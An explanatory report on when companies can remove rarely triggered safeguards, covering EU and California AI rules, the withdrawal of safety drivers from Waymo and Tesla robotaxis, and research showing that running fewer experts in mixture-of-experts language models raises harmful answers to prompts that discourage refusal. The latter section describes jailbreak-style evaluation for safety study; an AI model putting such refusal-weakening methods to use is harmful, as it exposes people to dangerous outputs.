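The AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, which include some biometric systems and some AI in regulated products. Providers must check that a system meets these requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers carry out the assessment themselves. Article 43(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Commission's *Recital 128* page explains that a system should be treated as new if it undergoes a change that may affect its compliance. Removing a safeguard that the provider relied on for compliance would probably be such a change, even if the safeguard had rarely been triggered.

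These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems for listed uses that are already on the market by the first date will generally face the requirements only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards. A provider that removes a safeguard from such a system in 2028 could therefore bring the whole system under the requirements. A separate deadline in 2030 applies to systems for public authorities.

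#### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A chatbot company that develops its own model may fall under different provisions. Article 55 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

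Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. Under that chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for safeguards being bypassed or switched off. They can choose how to achieve this, so a signatory may drop a filter if its other measures keep the risk acceptable.

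The Code requires most of the written record described above. In its report on a model, a signatory must justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These conditions are similar to triggers for reinstating a safeguard. The signatory must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full capabilities. This comparison resembles an ablation test but does not isolate each safeguard's contribution. Signatories must log what changed and why when they revise the report or their general safety framework, and they must keep descriptions of their safeguards for at least ten years after the model's release.

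It is less clear whether a company that had relied on a separate filter in its justification could switch the filter off first and finish the updated report within a "reasonable amount of time". If a deliberate change to a model makes a new report necessary, Samwald and colleagues require the signatory to finish the report and a full risk assessment before the change reaches the market. A separate filter is arguably not part of the model, and the chapter covers models rather than complete AI systems, but signatories also have to consider the surrounding software when they assess risks. The company would have to update the report whether or not the filter counts as part of the model. The safer reading is that the assessment comes first, which is also the only order in which it can prevent harm.

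#### California's SB 53

SB 53's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law's disclosure duties took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and review it every year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

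A developer that has promised a filter in its framework therefore breaks the law if it removes the filter while the promise still stands. But it can change the framework without anyone approving its reasons, and it has up to 30 days to publish them, so the public may learn of a change only after it has happened. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification", which leaves developers some room to treat the loss of one filter as immaterial. They would still risk a penalty for making a materially false statement about their compliance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, half the hypothetical filter's yearly cost.

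#### Bans that depend on safeguards

The Digital Omnibus comes closest to requiring companies to keep a safeguard. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems whose purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick explains that the bans also cover systems with other purposes if such images are foreseeable and reproducible because the system lacks reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. An image generator that is legal with its filter could become illegal without it. The provider may replace the filter with another effective safeguard, but if testers could reproduce the images once the filter was gone, the fact that it had rarely been triggered would probably be no defence.

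## Removing the human safety driver from automated cars

Companies that build automated cars have already withdrawn one safeguard, the human safety driver, in stages. As the software improves, the driver takes over less often but costs the same, and a taxi service that pays someone to sit in every car saves no labour. Every company that wants to run driverless taxis therefore has to decide when to remove the driver. Waymo (2025), which runs such taxis in several American cities, acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready to operate without one.

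### What an intervention count measures

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars to report their disengagements every year. These are occasions when the safety driver took control because of a technology failure or some other concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) records more than 9 million test miles for the latest reporting year, which ended in November 2025.

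Each disengagement is an activation of the safeguard, so counting disengagements has the same weaknesses as counting blocked chatbot requests. Cautious drivers take over when they don't need to, and inattentive ones miss real errors. A company can also lower its count by telling drivers to tolerate small mistakes or by testing on easy roads. If one company reports a disengagement every 20,000 miles in a quiet suburb and another reports one every 5,000 miles in central San Francisco, those figures don't show which car is better.

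The reports also omit driving outside California, on private roads, in simulation, or under a deployment permit, so when a company moves its most reliable cars from testing to commercial service, they disappear from its count. The California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

California adopted autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. Companies will report system failures, immobilised cars, hard braking and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Sensors can record hard braking whether or not anyone is at the wheel, so a regulator could compare a company's figures before and after it removes its safety drivers.

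The same rules require a manufacturer to test for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to run a commercial service. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Nearly all the evidence has to come from the safety case, because the mileage alone proves little. If a car drove 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, the rule of three would put its injury-crash rate below 60 per million miles, which is about 16 times the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark for human drivers.

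### Replaying interventions in simulation

To find out which interventions were necessary, a developer can simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe Waymo's procedure:

1. Give the software the car's position and speed just before the disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulate the car's path for the next few seconds.
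2. Check whether this path overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else on the road.
3. If it does, replace the other person's recorded path with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the impact speed, the angle and the kind of object hit.

The third step prevents false alarms. For example, the car might slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the driver might take over and speed up again. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind runs into it because that vehicle follows its recorded path, whereas a real motorist would probably have braked.

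Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators in 2019, and Waymo simulated what would have happened if the operators had not disengaged automated mode. Schwall and colleagues list 47 contacts over these miles and another 65,000 driverless miles, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 only in simulation. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so the operators must have disengaged more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles. They prevented a contact about once every 210,000 miles. The gap is this large partly because Waymo counted every exit from automated mode, a broader definition of disengagement than California's.

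The operators were useful even though 99.9% of their interventions were unnecessary. Of the eight most severe contacts, in which an airbag deployed or would have, five occurred only in simulation because an operator had stepped in.

These results depend on Waymo's own models of human behaviour, which give a single response to each situation although real people vary. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. They sensibly replayed each event with the software the car was running at the time. Newer software might have avoided more contacts, but its developers had already learned from those events.

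### How Waymo approves a driverless release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo applies before releasing a new version of its driverless system.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have reduced them to target |
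| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that other people start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
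| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in set scenarios and on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause grave injuries, and how often staff discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
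| Risk management | Review of every remaining risk above "very low", with deadlines |
| Field safety | Monitoring after release, with the power to suspend the service |

Waymo accounts for interventions through the predicted collision risk, which combines actual and simulated collisions and near misses from testing and earlier service. None of the twelve criteria is a count of interventions. Waymo uses miles driven by older versions only while those versions remain relevant to the new one. For collision avoidance, it can compare the car with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger, a harder standard than the average motorist.

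Three groups inside the company take part in the decision. Each method has a responsible expert, who reports on the release and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior managers combines the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. The board also limits how many miles the fleet may drive, divides those miles among cities and sets the pace of the rollout. Like the chatbot company's 1% trial, these limits reduce the harm an undetected fault could do.

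Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, which is the main weakness for outsiders. They think industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo fixes its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to excuse a bad result, but then weighs the twelve results by judgement. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases. A separate team writes the safety case and another reviewer checks it for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. Outsiders can see that the procedure is thorough, but not whether a release passed easily or narrowly.

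### Waymo's crash record

Once the cars drive without anyone at the wheel, their crash rate is a direct test of the decision to remove the safety driver. Waymo announced in *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* had accepted two peer-reviewed studies of how time and location affect crash risk. In the study of time, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

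| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

Waymo's cars do more of their driving in dense areas and late at night than most people do. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that human drivers with the same pattern would be in 1.41 to 1.71 times as many crashes as the average motorist, and they adjusted the comparison accordingly. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would still be about 69% to 75%.

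*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found broadly similar results over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

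*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) found that injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most, by 96% over 56.7 million miles. Nearly half the contacts that operators prevented in 2019 were angled collisions, which typically happen where paths cross. The software has probably become much better at handling the conflicts where it once most needed a person.

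Waymo also publishes a running total of its driverless miles, which reached 271.3 million in June 2026. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. But Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't be used to compare death rates.

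All these studies compare a driverless car with a human motorist. To measure what the safety driver contributed, a researcher would have to compare the same car with and without one. IIHS counted 89 Waymo crashes serious enough to report, 25 of them under supervision, but it had no mileage for supervised driving and so could not calculate a supervised crash rate. The record therefore supports Waymo's decision to run without safety drivers, though a supervised fleet might have crashed even less.

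Other companies have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but not miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data but cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

### Tesla's removal of monitors in Austin

Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. According to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025), the service began with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. Within days, NHTSA was looking into apparent traffic violations.

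In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that some drives now had "no safety monitor in the car". SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* points out that he worded this carefully, because passengers' videos showed another car following the taxi. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reports a claim that the monitors had moved to the second car, but nobody had officially confirmed that car's purpose. If the claim is true, Tesla moved the safeguard rather than removing it.

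By August 2026, Tesla's shift to unsupervised rides in Austin seemed more complete. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that all 170 tracked rides in the city had been unsupervised and put the number of cars at 54. Some earlier rides had used remote human drivers. The tracked rides are only a sample, so they do not prove that every trip was unsupervised.

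In the announcements quoted by SlashGear and BGR, Musk and Tesla cited no test results, intervention rate or target as grounds for removing the safety monitors. Musk congratulated Tesla's AI team, and the company called the rides "full unsupervised". The monitors' infrequent interventions may have influenced the decision, but Tesla did not cite them.

IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot turn Tesla's crash reports into a rate. Published mileage would make Tesla's service much easier to judge. If 54 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 2 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about six injury crashes over that distance, at the rate of 3.25 per million miles that Waymo uses for Austin, so two or fewer would be fairly good evidence that Tesla's cars did better. Serious injuries would take far longer to assess,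 because at the same annual mileage human drivers would have only about one such crash every three years.

In early September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel. Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, reported a day later that NHTSA was in contact with the company. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) calls the same step a probe and notes that the cars lack brake pedals and mirrors, which US vehicles typically must have. The design also makes it harder to bring back a safety driver, who could return to a Model Y the next morning but would have no steering wheel in a Cybercab.

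### Why supervisors become less reliable

Unlike a filter, a person performs worse after a long time without having to act. Psychologists call the loss of attention during long monitoring the vigilance decrement, and *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists a low rate of critical events among its causes. McWilliams and Ward (2021) explain in *Underload on the Road* that partly automated driving gives people so little to do that they respond less well when the car fails.

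The effect of rarity is clearest in an experiment on visual search that Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in *Nature* in 2005. They asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task similar to screening baggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. Making tools rarer was enough by itself to raise this probability of failure on demand, to 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool and to 30% when one in a hundred did. The volunteers also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

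Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of the misses were hasty key presses. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared in their version of the task. Baggage screeners can correct a miss by calling the bag back, but a driver at 40 mph has little time to correct one. Searching still pictures also differs from watching a road, so the 30% is not an estimate for safety drivers.

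*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* reports a study that measured the brain responses of 20 people in a driving simulator, in sessions of about five minutes. The responses indicated that people paid less attention under partial automation even in that short time, and that attention fell further as the sessions went on, with or without automation. A supervisor or a sensor can notice when a tired motorist drifts in the lane, but an automated car keeps steering straight while its driver's mind wanders, so the company needs some other way to detect the lapse.

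### Removing the driver or finding a better replacement

Safety drivers become less valuable as their vigilance declines, but by less than people may assume. The next table uses invented figures for a car before and after its software improves. At $30 an hour and an average speed of 20 mph, a driver costs $1.5 million per million miles.

| Per million miles | Early software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
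| Errors that would cause a crash | 100 | 1 |
| Share of errors the driver misses | 10% | 40% |
| Crashes the driver prevents | 90 | 0.6 |
| Crashes that still happen | 10 | 0.4 |
| Cost of each prevented crash | about $17,000 | $2.5 million |

The less attentive driver still prevents more than half of the remaining crashes. The economic case for removing the driver comes mostly from the hundredfold fall in errors, and only a little from the driver's lapses. At the same wage and speed, Waymo's operators in 2019 would have cost about $1.8 million for each airbag-level contact they prevented. A company could reasonably spend that money on better software instead, provided the car's crash rate without a driver is acceptable.

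Safety drivers' poor vigilance is a better reason not to rely on them than to remove them. Uber suppressed its car's emergency braking because it assumed the operator in Tempe would respond. An engineer who expects supervisors to miss 40% of errors would keep the automatic brakes on and test the car as if nobody were supervising it. A company can also make the supervisor more reliable with shorter shifts, a second person or a camera that detects inattention, although each adds to the cost of a safeguard the company hopes to withdraw.

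Remote assistance avoids much of the vigilance problem because the car requests help when it is stuck or its software has low confidence, so nobody has to watch it continuously. If each car makes one request every ten hours and an assistant serves 20 cars, a request arrives every half hour on average. This keeps the assistant in practice, and the company pays one wage instead of 20. The California DMV's new rules set training and qualification standards for remote assistants and for remote drivers, who control the car themselves. A remote driver who continuously watches one car would be as prone to boredom as a person in the front seat, and would also have to deal with any delay in the video link.

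However, a remote assistant can help only with problems that the car recognises. Uber's alert in Tempe came too late for anyone to act on, whether in the car or elsewhere. Even if the car requests help promptly, at 40 mph it travels about 180 metres in the ten seconds an assistant might need to understand the scene. Remote assistance can therefore replace the safety driver when a car is stranded behind a fire engine, but not when a pedestrian steps into its path. The second case requires automatic braking, preferably with a separate detection system that does not share the main software's errors.

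## Cutting seldom-used parts of a language model to save computation

Uber chose to switch off Volvo's automatic braking and Waymo chose to withdraw its safety drivers, but a company can also remove a safeguard by accident. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes small changes throughout the model rather than adding a separate part that engineers could switch off. Engineers who want the model to run faster or use less memory may remove parts that seem to contribute little. They usually check afterwards that it still answers exam questions and writes working code, but these checks don't show whether it has begun to answer dangerous requests more often.

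### Mixture-of-experts models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a layer contains many subnetworks, called experts. A small network called the router sends each token to a few of them and gives each chosen expert a weight. The layer then adds up the results:

layer output = w₁ × output of expert 1 + … + wₖ × output of expert k

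Here k is the number of experts chosen for each token. The open model Qwen3-30B uses 8 of 128 experts in each layer, and Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896. The model can therefore be very large while doing little computation per token, but all its experts must stay in memory. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters in one Qwen model belong to experts, which take up about 240 gigabytes.

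Engineers can economise in two ways.

| | Deleting experts | Running fewer experts per token |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Some experts disappear from the model permanently | Each token goes to, say, 6 experts instead of 8, and all 128 stay available |
| Basis for the choice | A score calculated on sample text, sometimes simply how often each expert is used | The router's weights for that token |
| Main saving | Memory | Computing time |
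| How to undo it | Load the original model again | Change a setting back |

Developers can delete an expert because it is seldom used, whereas running fewer experts per token skips those with the lowest weights for the current token, even if other tokens use them constantly.

### Running two thirds of the chosen experts

In *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran nine MoE models with about two thirds of the experts the routers had chosen. The models kept 98.8% of their original performance on average. The team timed four of them at similar settings, and these ran roughly 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. An operator can make this change by altering one number in the configuration.

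Deeper cuts did more damage, and the amount varied by task. With two experts per token instead of eight, Qwen3-30B kept 60.4% of its score on factual questions but only 13.5% on mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues explain that errors can build up over a long answer because each step depends on the ones before. They used eleven benchmarks to catch such differences, but none of them tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

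### What happened to refusals

In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested whether MoE models refuse harmful requests when they run with fewer experts. They gave nine models 472 harmful requests from two public collections, both as written and inside two published prompts that discourage refusal. Each model answered every request with its usual number of experts and again with about two thirds of that number, as in an ablation test. An automatic judge labelled each answer safe or harmful.

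The speedup depended on how many requests the computer handled at once. With eight requests running together (a batch size of 8), the six models that the team timed generated text 15 to 28% faster. At a batch size of 128, four of the six sped up by at most 5%. The processor spends much of its time reading experts from memory, and with 128 requests it must still read nearly all of them, because at least one request needs each.

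The next table gives the results for the seven models in the main test. The last two columns are for one of the two prompts that discourage refusal.

| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests, all experts | Change with two thirds | Harmful answers when the prompt discourages refusal, all experts | Change with two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7.6% | 0.0 points | 46.6% | +18.4 points |
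| OLMoE | 3.4% | −0.6 | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12.3% | +3.4 | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite | 8.7% | +0.8 | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | −0.6 | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.3% | 0.0 | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight | 37.3% | −4.9 | 86.9% | −5.3 |

The three largest rises in the last column are statistically significant, while Qwen3-30B and Moonlight became safer. The two models the team added later gave significantly more harmful answers only when they lost more than a third of their experts.

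Chance cannot explain the result for Qwen1.5-MoE. The reduction turned 101 safe answers harmful and about 14 harmful answers safe. When the team reran the unchanged model with the requests in a different order, 9 answers became harmful and 11 became safe.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the automatic judge counted many partial answers as harmful. Two people labeled answers from Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite without knowing which version had produced each one. Counting only clearly harmful answers, they found a rise of 13.6 points on Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.5 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though the smaller rise could be chance. With partial answers included, the rise on DeepSeek-V2-Lite was 4.7 points. They did not label OLMoE's answers.

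A team that tested only plain requests would have seen no change on Qwen1.5-MoE. If one dangerous request in ten comes with a prompt that discourages refusal, and every harmful answer counts as a failure, the reduction raises the probability of failure on demand from about 0.12 to 0.13. If half of the dangerous requests come with such a prompt, the probability rises from about 0.27 to 0.36. The reduction therefore weakens the safeguard mostly when someone is trying to get around it.

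### Why ordinary tests missed the change

Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.8 points on the eight models for which Potraghloo and colleagues report accuracy. An engineer would reasonably accept such a small loss for a 20% gain in speed.

On another common test, a set of harmless questions designed to provoke wrongful refusals, Qwen1.5-MoE refused 24.0% of the questions before the change and 18.8% with fewer experts. Someone tracking false activations could have taken this for an improvement, although the model was also refusing fewer harmful requests.

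The team also tried a quantized version of Qwen1.5-MoE, which stores its numbers with less precision. It lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, but its rate of harmful answers fell by 8.5 points, so a larger loss of accuracy does not imply a larger loss of refusals.

The effect seems to depend on the model's design. Some models rescale the weights of the remaining experts so that they add up to the same total as before. In the others, dropping experts also weakens the layer's output. All five models that do not rescale gave significantly more harmful answers at some level of reduction. Among the four that do, only Qwen3-30B did so, and only with two experts out of eight, when its accuracy had already collapsed. With only nine models, this is a reason to be more suspicious of models that do not rescale, but it can't replace testing the particular model. For example, Ling-lite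 rescales its weights, but its harmful answers still rose by 6.8 points with the other prompt that discourages refusal.

### Restoring the experts where refusals depend on them

On Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that turned harmful already differed from the original at the first token. SafeStart therefore runs all the usual experts while the model reads the prompt and writes the first eight tokens of its answer, then switches to the smaller number. In the timed tests on Qwen1.5-MoE, 95.6% of generated tokens still used fewer experts.

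The team then fixed its settings and method of analysis, and tested SafeStart on 889 harmful requests that it had not used to choose them. The table shows the change in harmful answers compared with the original model, using the same prompt that discourages refusal.

| Model | 472 requests, fewer experts throughout | 472 requests, with SafeStart | 889 new requests, fewer experts throughout | 889 new requests, with SafeStart |
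|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +18.4 points | −0.6 points | +21.4 points | +0.6 points |
| OLMoE | +9.5 | +1.3 | +10.3 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +6.6 | +0.6 | +5.8 | +2.6 |

On the new requests, the team could rule out a rise of more than 3 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE, but not for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the repair removed only just over half of the increase.

SafeStart kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at batch sizes of 8 and 32. In a simulated live service on Qwen1.5-MoE, with one to four requests arriving per second, it kept 60 to 65%. It loses the time the reduction would have saved in reading the prompt.

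The repair also makes a deeper cut possible. When the three models used only half of their experts after the opening, they ran 38 to 44% faster than the originals at a batch size of 8, and the rate of harmful answers to the new requests rose by at most 3.9 points. On these models, running half of the experts with SafeStart was faster and safer than running two thirds without it, although it probably lowered school mathematics scores by a few points.

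SafeStart protects only the opening of an answer, so it worked less well against prompts that delay the model's decision to refuse. In one such test on Ling-lite, harmful answers rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 without it. Potraghloo and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the repair and adapt to it. Their largest model has 57 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots, so the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it would be in other models.

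### Deleting experts by frequency

To delete experts permanently, engineers run sample text through the model, score every expert and remove the lowest scorers in each layer. The simplest score is frequency, the number of tokens the router sends to the expert. Like a count of a filter's activations, this score doesn't measure how much each use matters.

The main rival, REAP, comes from Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2026), in *REAP the Experts*. It scores an expert by the average size of its contribution when the router chooses it:

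REAP score = average of (weight × size of the expert's output), over the tokens that use the expert

Suppose one expert handles 1,000 tokens and contributes 0.1 to each, while another handles 20 tokens and contributes 2 to each. Pruning by frequency would remove the second expert, while REAP, which compares contribution per token, would remove the first. Lasby and colleagues report that two large models wrote code almost as well after REAP removed half of their experts.

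Song and Zheng (2026) object in *RAZOR* that even a large contribution may be replaceable. Suppose three equally weighted experts output 8, 3 and 10, so the layer outputs their average, 7. Deleting the expert with the smallest output, 3, would move the average to 9. Deleting the one that outputs 8 would move it only to 6.5, because the other two together nearly make up for its loss. Their method therefore scores each expert by how much the layer's output would change if that expert were removed and the router brought in a replacement.

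They compared the criteria on nine tasks, mostly mathematics, coding and following instructions. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Model and share of experts deleted | Original model | Frequency | Output size | REAP | RAZOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 25% | 44.8 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 44.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 50% | 44.8 | 27.9 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 25% | 61.6 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
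| Qwen3.6-35B, 50% | 61.6 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 58.7 |

Deleting the least frequently used experts came last every time. Tseng and colleagues found much the same with other models, where this approach finished last of five methods in 43 of 54 conditions. Their own method also takes into account which pairs of experts tend to be used together, and its advantage was greatest when they deleted 40 to 50% of the experts. Both teams were promoting a new method, so their rankings of the leading methods should be treated with some caution, but neither had an obvious reason to make deletion by frequency look worse than the other baselines.

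The evidence against pruning experts by usage applies more to simple counts within one layer than to usage in general. In *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts*, Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026) follow tokens from layer to layer and estimate how often the model's routes pass through each expert in the long run. After they deleted half of GPT-OSS-20B's experts by this measure and briefly retrained the model, it kept 92.6% of its original performance on average, compared with 89.4% for REAP.

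None of these rankings measures refusals. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) found across five MoE models that how often an expert is used does not show how much a model's refusals depend on it.

Another problem is that the sample text may contain no dangerous requests. Goel and colleagues used 250 samples to estimate their routes. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 250 requests has only about a 2.5% chance of including one. An expert that matters mainly for dangerous requests could then look useless because nothing in the sample required it. Engineers can add harmful requests to the sample, but they would still have to test the finished model.

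### Agreement with the original model

Some teams also check how closely a smaller model's predictions match those of the original. Song and Zheng did this for several kinds of text, including safety-related inputs, but they warn that a close match does not show that the model is safe or has kept its alignment. They recommend separate safety tests before anyone deploys a model with deleted experts.

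There are two good reasons for their warning. The measure averages over many tokens, but a single token can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. The original model may also be unsafe. Moonlight gave harmful answers to 37.3% of plain requests with all its experts running, so a perfect copy would do the same. This limits SafeStart too, because it aims to restore the original model's refusal rate, however low that was.

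A "safety" score may not cover refusals. Goel and colleagues report one that measures gender bias, truthfulness and moral reasoning instead. When they deleted half of GPT-OSS-20B's experts at random, its accuracy on science and medical questions fell from 56.8% to 44.8%, while its safety score fell only from 58.2 to 57.8. Readers can learn almost nothing from that score about how the deletion affected refusals.

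### Rare losses behind a steady average

Researchers had noticed this problem before MoE models became common. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues published *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, a study of image classifiers from which they had removed the connections with the smallest weights. Average accuracy held up well, but the damage was concentrated in a small share of the images, many of them rare or unusual. The study did not cover refusals or the removal of whole experts, but the same arithmetic applies. If one in 1,000 test questions is of a rare kind and the smaller model fails every such question, its average score falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

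Later work has found similar effects in language models. Hua, Lotfi and Chen studied 50 quantized models in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They found that up to 21% of individual answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Answers that were uncertain before quantization were 3 to 11 times as likely to change. A paired comparison like SafeStart's would reveal those switches because it tracks each request separately.

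Evidence on quantization and safety is mixed. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto found that quantization consistently made models less safe and less fair, whereas the quantized Qwen1.5-MoE in the SafeStart tests gave fewer harmful answers. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* compares several methods on two MoE models and concludes that quantization is generally more stable than deleting or merging experts, though not neutral. In that study, some models with heavier cuts looked less erratic on selected fairness tests even as their answers to the same prompts drifted further from those of the original models.

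Commercial users face the same difficulty in less dangerous forms. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), a study of multilingual business tasks, attributes most of the loss from compression to broken output formats, untranslated phrases and overly long answers, which benchmark averages do not show. It recommends deleting no more than 25% of experts in products that generate text and testing every language separately.

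A refusal test adds little work when the chatbot company changes the number of experts its model runs. Potraghloo and colleagues report that running and judging 1,416 requests, enough to cover their 472 requests in all three forms, takes minutes on a single graphics processor. The test matters most if the company has already withdrawn its filter because refusal training covered the same failures. The company's triggers for reinstating the filter include a new model, and a change in the number of experts should count as a new model even though the name and MMLU score stay the same.

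## How AI companies decide to keep, relax or drop safeguards

No leading AI company appears to have said publicly that it dropped a model safeguard because it was rarely triggered, though Amazon and Meta cited low use when they removed privacy settings. The lack of public statements is weak evidence about private decisions, since a company can raise a filter's threshold or switch off a monitor without announcing it. Leading AI companies have relaxed some of their published safety commitments, but they gave other reasons.

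### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic pledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The pledge required Anthropic to stop work on a new model if its safeguards weren't ready. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026.

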